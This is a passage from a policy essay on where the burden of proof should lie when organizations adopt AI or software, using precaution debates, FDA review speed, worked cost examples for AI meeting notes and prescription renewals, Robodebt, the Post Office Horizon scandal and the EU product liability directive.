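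Putting the burden of proof on the proposer doesn't guarantee evidence. The FDA, US federal agencies and the NHS all do this, and the results range from a clearance file for every device to no safety case for most tools. Whether the judge is independent seems to explain more of this gap than how the duty is worded. A device maker can't approve its own submission, while a hospital can start using an AI scribe before writing its safety case, or without ever writing one.

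People also produce good evidence when they have no duty to, as Epoch AI did by testing models on its own work and the University of Michigan did by testing Epic's sepsis model. Anthropic, by contrast, accepted the burden of proof and still couldn't tell whether its models posed a serious biological risk, and moving the burden to someone else wouldn't have made the results clearer.

Only the company mandates put the burden of proof on objectors from the start, and they mostly concern office work, where mistakes are often easy to fix. If managers examine fewer risks under these mandates, the reason could be the rule or the lower stakes, and we can't tell which from these cases.

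A large company could run an experiment to test whether the burden of proof affects how many AI errors its staff catch. It could choose 20 of its 40 departments at random and require them to show that an AI tool is safe before using it. In the other 20, anyone who objected to the tool would have to show that it isn't safe. After six months, an outside team could audit 500 AI outputs from each department. If 1 in 1,000 outputs had a serious failure, the audit would find only about 20 across the whole company, too few to compare the two groups. If the team also planted ten errors in each department's work, it would have 200 in each group and could count how many the staff had caught.

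## Which defaults serve safety

Every default produces mistakes. An organization that keeps a task with people until somebody proves that AI does it safely will reject some systems that would have helped, while one that hands the task to AI until somebody proves harm will adopt some systems that hurt people. Environmental lawyers were debating which mistake is worse decades before companies used chatbots.

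### Precaution and permission

The precautionary position puts the burden of proof on the proposer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports that at least 14 international documents contain some version of it. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 wrote a strict version, under which the proponent of a risky activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, want the same for AI. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, quotes their view that companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful".

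Supporters of precaution put the burden of proof on the proposer, arguing that harm may be impossible to undo and that the proposer has the data. Supporters of a permissive default put it on the objector, arguing that delay also hurts people and that anyone can raise doubts about something new. An article from the Hoover Institution cites blood transfusions, MRI scans and car air bags as technologies that brought some risk but removed far more.

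A small calculation shows when it matters that harm can't be undone. Suppose a company thinks an AI system is equally likely to be good or bad. Over two years, a good system would earn $100,000 and a bad one would lose $100,000. A three-month test would show which it is. If the company tests first, a good system earns $87,500 because it misses three months of gains, and a bad one loses nothing, so the average is $43,750. If the company goes live immediately, a good system earns the full $100,000 and a bad one loses $12,500 before the company switches it off, so the average is the same.

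If a bad system instead does all its damage in the first week, for example by leaking customers' bank details, going live is worth nothing on average, while testing first is still worth $43,750. A bad system can lose $100,000 in both versions, but in this one switching it off doesn't help. If switching it off does stop the damage and a bad system loses only half as much, going live is slightly better than testing.

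The argument about data applies to any task, because the software team, unlike the customer, can run 3,000 test cases. But an experienced clerk may know much better than the proposer which letters the system will get wrong.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires a proposer to establish safety before going ahead. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", not that it makes regulators too strict.

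The precautionary principle forbids steps that create a risk of harm. In the cases people argue about, refusing to act also creates a risk. If a state bans AI prescription renewals, some patients will run out of pills, but if it allows them, some will stay on the wrong drug. A regulator who took the principle literally would have to forbid both the renewals and the ban.

Sunstein thinks people still find the principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more sharply than gains they never had, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones. Many also believe that nature is basically benign. When an organization hands a task to AI, the equivalent mistake is to assume that its staff don't make errors. A hospital that worries about an AI scribe leaving out an allergy may never have counted how often tired doctors leave allergies out of their own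 notes.

One reply to Sunstein is that he attacks an extreme version of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and requires only that governments not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A regulator can follow this rule and still compare risks. Sunstein accepts that precaution can work as a kind of insurance and push governments to look at neglected problems. He also cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments acted too slowly.

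Other writers narrow the principle so that it does give guidance. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applies it only when decision-makers can't assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, care little about the extra gains from taking the risk, and find the worst outcome unacceptable. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

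Using AI to draft meeting notes meets none of Gardiner's conditions. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the worst outcome is unacceptable and nobody can estimate its probability well. People who argue about pausing AI mostly disagree about the gains, since some of them expect the next models to help cure diseases and consider that an important gain.

For most handovers, Sunstein's advice to look at the risks on both sides seems right, and the threshold L/(L + G) does that. But the threshold is useful only if someone can estimate a rough probability to compare with it. When nobody can, his advice gives no more guidance than the principle he rejected, and the default decides the outcome.

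### What slow approval costs

Some of the best evidence on the harm from delay comes from medicines. In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and work to deadlines. Approvals got faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the quicker access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that drugs submitted in those years and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

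On those figures, speed saved at least two and a half times as many years of life as it took away. But the economists calculated the years saved from financial gains instead of counting patients who lived longer, and their estimate of harm includes only problems that somebody noticed.

The 1992 law left companies with the burden of showing that their drugs worked, but they got an answer sooner because more people were reading the evidence. An organization worried about delay can often add reviewers too. One clerk would need about twelve weeks to check the 3,000 complaints in the energy supplier's test, but ten clerks could finish in a little over a week.

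Requiring proof before release can also reduce competition. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency behind the accountability report, thinks AI developers should be responsible for proving that their systems work as claimed. But it notes a concern that mandatory certification before release could favor companies already in the market. If certification costs $2 million, that is 20 cents per customer for a company with ten million customers and $200 per customer for a start-up with 10,000.

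OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Engine, which represents start-ups, feared a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Sunstein similarly says that European farmers invoke precaution to keep out American competitors. A company can want both safety and protection from competitors, so its support is weak evidence that licensing is a good idea.

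NTIA thinks certifying every AI system would be impractical. A public set of test cases, or fees that rise with revenue, would reduce the disadvantage for small companies without removing the duty to test.

### Internal notes and repeat prescriptions

Suppose a company with 1,000 internal meetings a month considers having AI draft the notes. A good tool saves five minutes a meeting, worth about $40,000 a year at $40 an hour. A bad one wastes $5,000 of people's time in its first month before the company drops it. With L at $5,000 and G at $40,000, going ahead makes sense if the tool has more than an 11% chance of being good. That is close to a permissive rule, so someone who objects would need strong evidence, and the cheapest way to get evidence is to try the tool for a month.

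The answer changes if the tool sends recordings to an outside company and some meetings discuss a merger. If a bad tool would cause a leak that costs $1 million, the threshold rises to 96%, even though the task is still drafting notes.

Suppose a group of clinics handles 100,000 prescription renewals a year. In 1% of cases the patient runs out of pills while waiting, and one in 100 of those patients comes to serious harm, such as a stroke, so waiting causes ten serious harms a year. An AI system would end the waits. A good system makes no serious mistakes, but a bad one wrongly renews one prescription in 1,000, and half of those mistakes seriously harm the patient. The bad system therefore causes 50 serious harms a year and prevents ten, a net increase of 40. If only health counts, the clinics should use the system if it has more than an 80% chance of being good.

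They could also have a physician approve each renewal, as in Utah's first phase. Suppose this takes a day, still prevents eight of the ten harms caused by waiting, and catches 80% of the AI's mistakes. A good system then prevents eight harms, and a bad one also prevents eight but causes ten. The threshold drops to 20%, so fairly weak evidence is enough to start.

Dropping the physician's approval later requires much more confidence that the system is good, because the clinics would then be comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a physician, not with the old waits. If the system is good, removing the physician prevents two more harms a year. If it is bad, the net loss rises from two harms a year to 40. The chance that the system is good must therefore be above 38/40, or 95%. Counting the physicians' time would lower that threshold. At five minutes a renewal, they spend 8,300 hours a year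 on approvals, enough for 25,000 appointments of 20 minutes.

These results depend heavily on how many patients run out of pills while they wait. If 10% ran out instead of 1%, waiting would cause 100 serious harms a year. Even the bad system would then prevent more harm than it caused, and removing the physician would make sense at 50%. To make this decision, clinics need to measure how long patients wait as well as the AI's errors.

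### Mixing the two positions

An organization can ask for more proof where a mistake would be severe or hard to undo, and almost none otherwise. But someone has to classify each use, and US agencies have often disagreed about how. The meeting notes also show that a task's name is a poor guide. Classifying a system by the worst thing it could do with the access it has works better. A team that wants a lower burden of proof can then remove the tool's permission to delete files or send data outside the organization, which also makes the tool safer.

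Proof in stages lets the proposer collect evidence in use while people are still checking. The early patients or customers bear more of the risk, and a company that has started is reluctant to stop. The size of the steps matters too. After n cases without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, by the rule of three. If the next stage has m cases, it could contain around

3m / n

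serious failures. When each stage is as large as everything before it, that comes to three. A company that starts with 250 checked cases would go on to totals of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Utah's contract went from 250 patients straight to another 1,000, which allows for 12. Smaller steps mean more decisions for the judge, but each one is short.

Approval can also lapse when the model changes, since a test of last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. If every update required a full retest, a customer whose vendor updates its model monthly would need more than three full-time people just for testing, assuming each test takes 500 hours. One comment to NTIA warned that licensing could delay the correction of errors in products already in use. A workable rule would let urgent fixes go live at once and require the test afterwards. For other updates, staff could run the old test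 cases through the new version and read only the answers that differ in substance. If one answer in ten differs, the work falls from 500 hours to 50. The FDA's change control plans are similar, since the maker and the regulator agree on the tests before the change.

Separating the judge from the proposer takes little effort inside a company. The head of another department could read the energy supplier's test report in an afternoon. Using an outside regulator has more drawbacks, partly because of how people assign blame. Newspapers report it when a regulator approves a bad device, but when it refuses a good one, nobody knows which patients would have done better. An outside judge therefore has a reason to be too strict, just as a proposer has a reason to be too lenient. Publishing how long decisions take, and how many products companies abandon while waiting, would at least make the strictness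 visible.

Requiring both sides to bring evidence would help with the objector's lack of time and money. The energy supplier could give its complaints clerk 20 paid hours, access to the test results, and the right to have the software team run any letter the clerk picks. At $40 an hour, the clerk's time would cost $800, compared with $20,000 for the team's own test, and the old gas-leak letters would be included in the test. Objections would also become more specific, because the clerk would have to pick letters to test instead of saying "I don't trust it." This works badly if the clerk reports to the manager who wants the AI. The company would still need a default for cases where evidence from both sides leaves the judge unsure.

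For an ordinary company, a separate judge is probably the best value, because the other designs all rely on someone deciding honestly whether a use, a stage or an update needs more proof.

### Robodebt

If nobody has to prove that a system works before launch, the people it harms may later have to prove that it was wrong. This happened to hundreds of thousands of Australians between 2015 and 2019 under a government scheme that became known as Robodebt.

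Welfare recipients in Australia report their income every two weeks. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with those reports. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the department generally treated the average as their real income and demanded money back.

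Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. Her benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She correctly receives $6,500 over the 13 fortnights without work. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to $50. The department would tell her that she owes $5,850, although she owes nothing.

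Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income never changes, but many people claim welfare because their income has just changed. Anyone could have found the error before launch by comparing the averages with payslips for 100 old cases.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. Each person could contest only their own debt, so a successful appeal didn't protect the next person. In November 2019 the government conceded the point in a Federal Court case. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

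### The English presumption that computers work

Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly. Before that, section 69 of a 1984 law required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the records. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended doing so in 1997, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the defense can show that the software may have been faulty, the burden moves back to whoever relies on the evidence.

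Showing that a system is faulty is difficult for someone who can't see inside it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting from 1999 to 2015. The evidence came from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself and controlled access to the records that might have cleared the accused. The faults came out in detail only after 555 subpostmasters sued together and a High Court judge examined the system in 2019. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in May 2024.

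Presuming that software works can lead to bad decisions even when the software is nearly always right. Suppose a chain has 10,000 branches and its accounting system reports a false shortfall at one branch in 500 each year. The system is right about 99.8% of branches, but if the chain presumes every shortfall is real, it will accuse 20 honest managers a year. If one manager in 1,000 steals, ten of the 30 branches with shortfalls have a thief, and two-thirds of the accused are innocent.

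The conviction figures should have raised the same doubt. Mayer Brown gives 90 convictions for the 11 years before 1999, about eight a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. Subpostmasters were unlikely to have become six times as dishonest, so something else had probably changed.

It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* argues that the convictions could have been avoided without changing the law if the prosecution had followed the rules on disclosing evidence. Both points are fair, but a court can assume a computer is reliable even if no lawyer quotes the presumption. Disclosure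 also helps only if the defense knows what to ask for and can pay someone to interpret the evidence.

The government asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. It suggested that the reform cover evidence that software generates, such as accounting figures or fraud alerts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

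In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti tried to speed up reform in the House of Lords by proposing to abolish the presumption and admit disputed computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), so the presumption remains. New court rules would have to answer Baroness Kidron's question of how someone accused by a faulty system could make their case "without having proper access to the system".

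In 2024 a minister argued that moving the burden of proof could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). In the March debate Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, answered that France, Germany and India all demand more proof and their courts still function. The government's proposed limits would also remove much of the extra work, since prosecutors could keep using text messages as before.

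Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, want the prosecution to bear the burden of proof, with three tiers of scrutiny. Complex probabilistic systems would get the most scrutiny, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules would get the least. Regulation matters in the lowest tier because a simple rule can still be wrong, as it was in Robodebt, where the error was a single division.

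American judges are considering something similar. Proposed Rule 707 (US Courts, 2025) would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine output offered without one, if the same statement from a person would count as expert evidence. The party offering the output would have to satisfy the judge that it meets the test. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee that drafts the rules of evidence reviewed the proposal in May 2026 (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

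### The EU makes it easier to sue

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives injured people more help. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but courts can presume some of this.

A court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence despite a court order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or the causal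 link, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a woman in France uses AI software to renew her blood thinner. She mentions black stools, a warning sign of bleeding in the stomach. The software renews the prescription anyway, and a week later she is in hospital. The chat record and the hospital's report make her claim plausible, so she can ask the court to order the maker to hand over its logs and test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it sends 4,000 pages of test data, the court can order the maker to present the data in a form she can understand. If she still can't work out why the software failed, the court can presume a defect as long as she shows one is likely.

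The maker now needs evidence to rebut the presumption. Test results showing that the software referred 300 patients with signs of bleeding to a physician would help, although she could answer that it didn't refer her. A maker that never tested for bleeding has little evidence to offer.

This gives companies a financial reason to test before launch. Suppose the software handles a million renewals a year and seriously harms a patient in one of every 100,000, at an average cost of €200,000 each, or €2 million a year in total. The maker expects to pay €100,000 a year if 5% of victims can prove their case and €1 million if half can. A test that costs €300,000 and halves the harm saves the maker €50,000 a year in the first case and €500,000 in the second, so it pays for itself within a year only in the second.

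Under the directive, a contract also can't limit the maker's liability to an injured person, so terms like Doctronic's old cap on damages would have no effect against such a claim. The maker can't avoid liability by blaming a defect on a later software update if it controlled the update. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time, whether or not the company itself looked for it.

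Victims may also benefit from one another's evidence, because customers using the same version of an AI model in effect have the same product. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's top court ruled in 2015 that pacemakers could count as defective if their product group failed much more often than normal, even without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty.

The incentive has gaps. A company that runs no tests has no test results to disclose, and some lawyers may advise clients not to look for problems that a court could later read about. Victims also have to realize that the software caused their injury. The woman in France can do so because she kept the chat record, but someone whose AI scribe left out an allergy may never know.

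The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. A shop owner whose payout goes to a stranger couldn't claim under it, and neither could someone who received a false debt notice or lost a job because of a voice bot.
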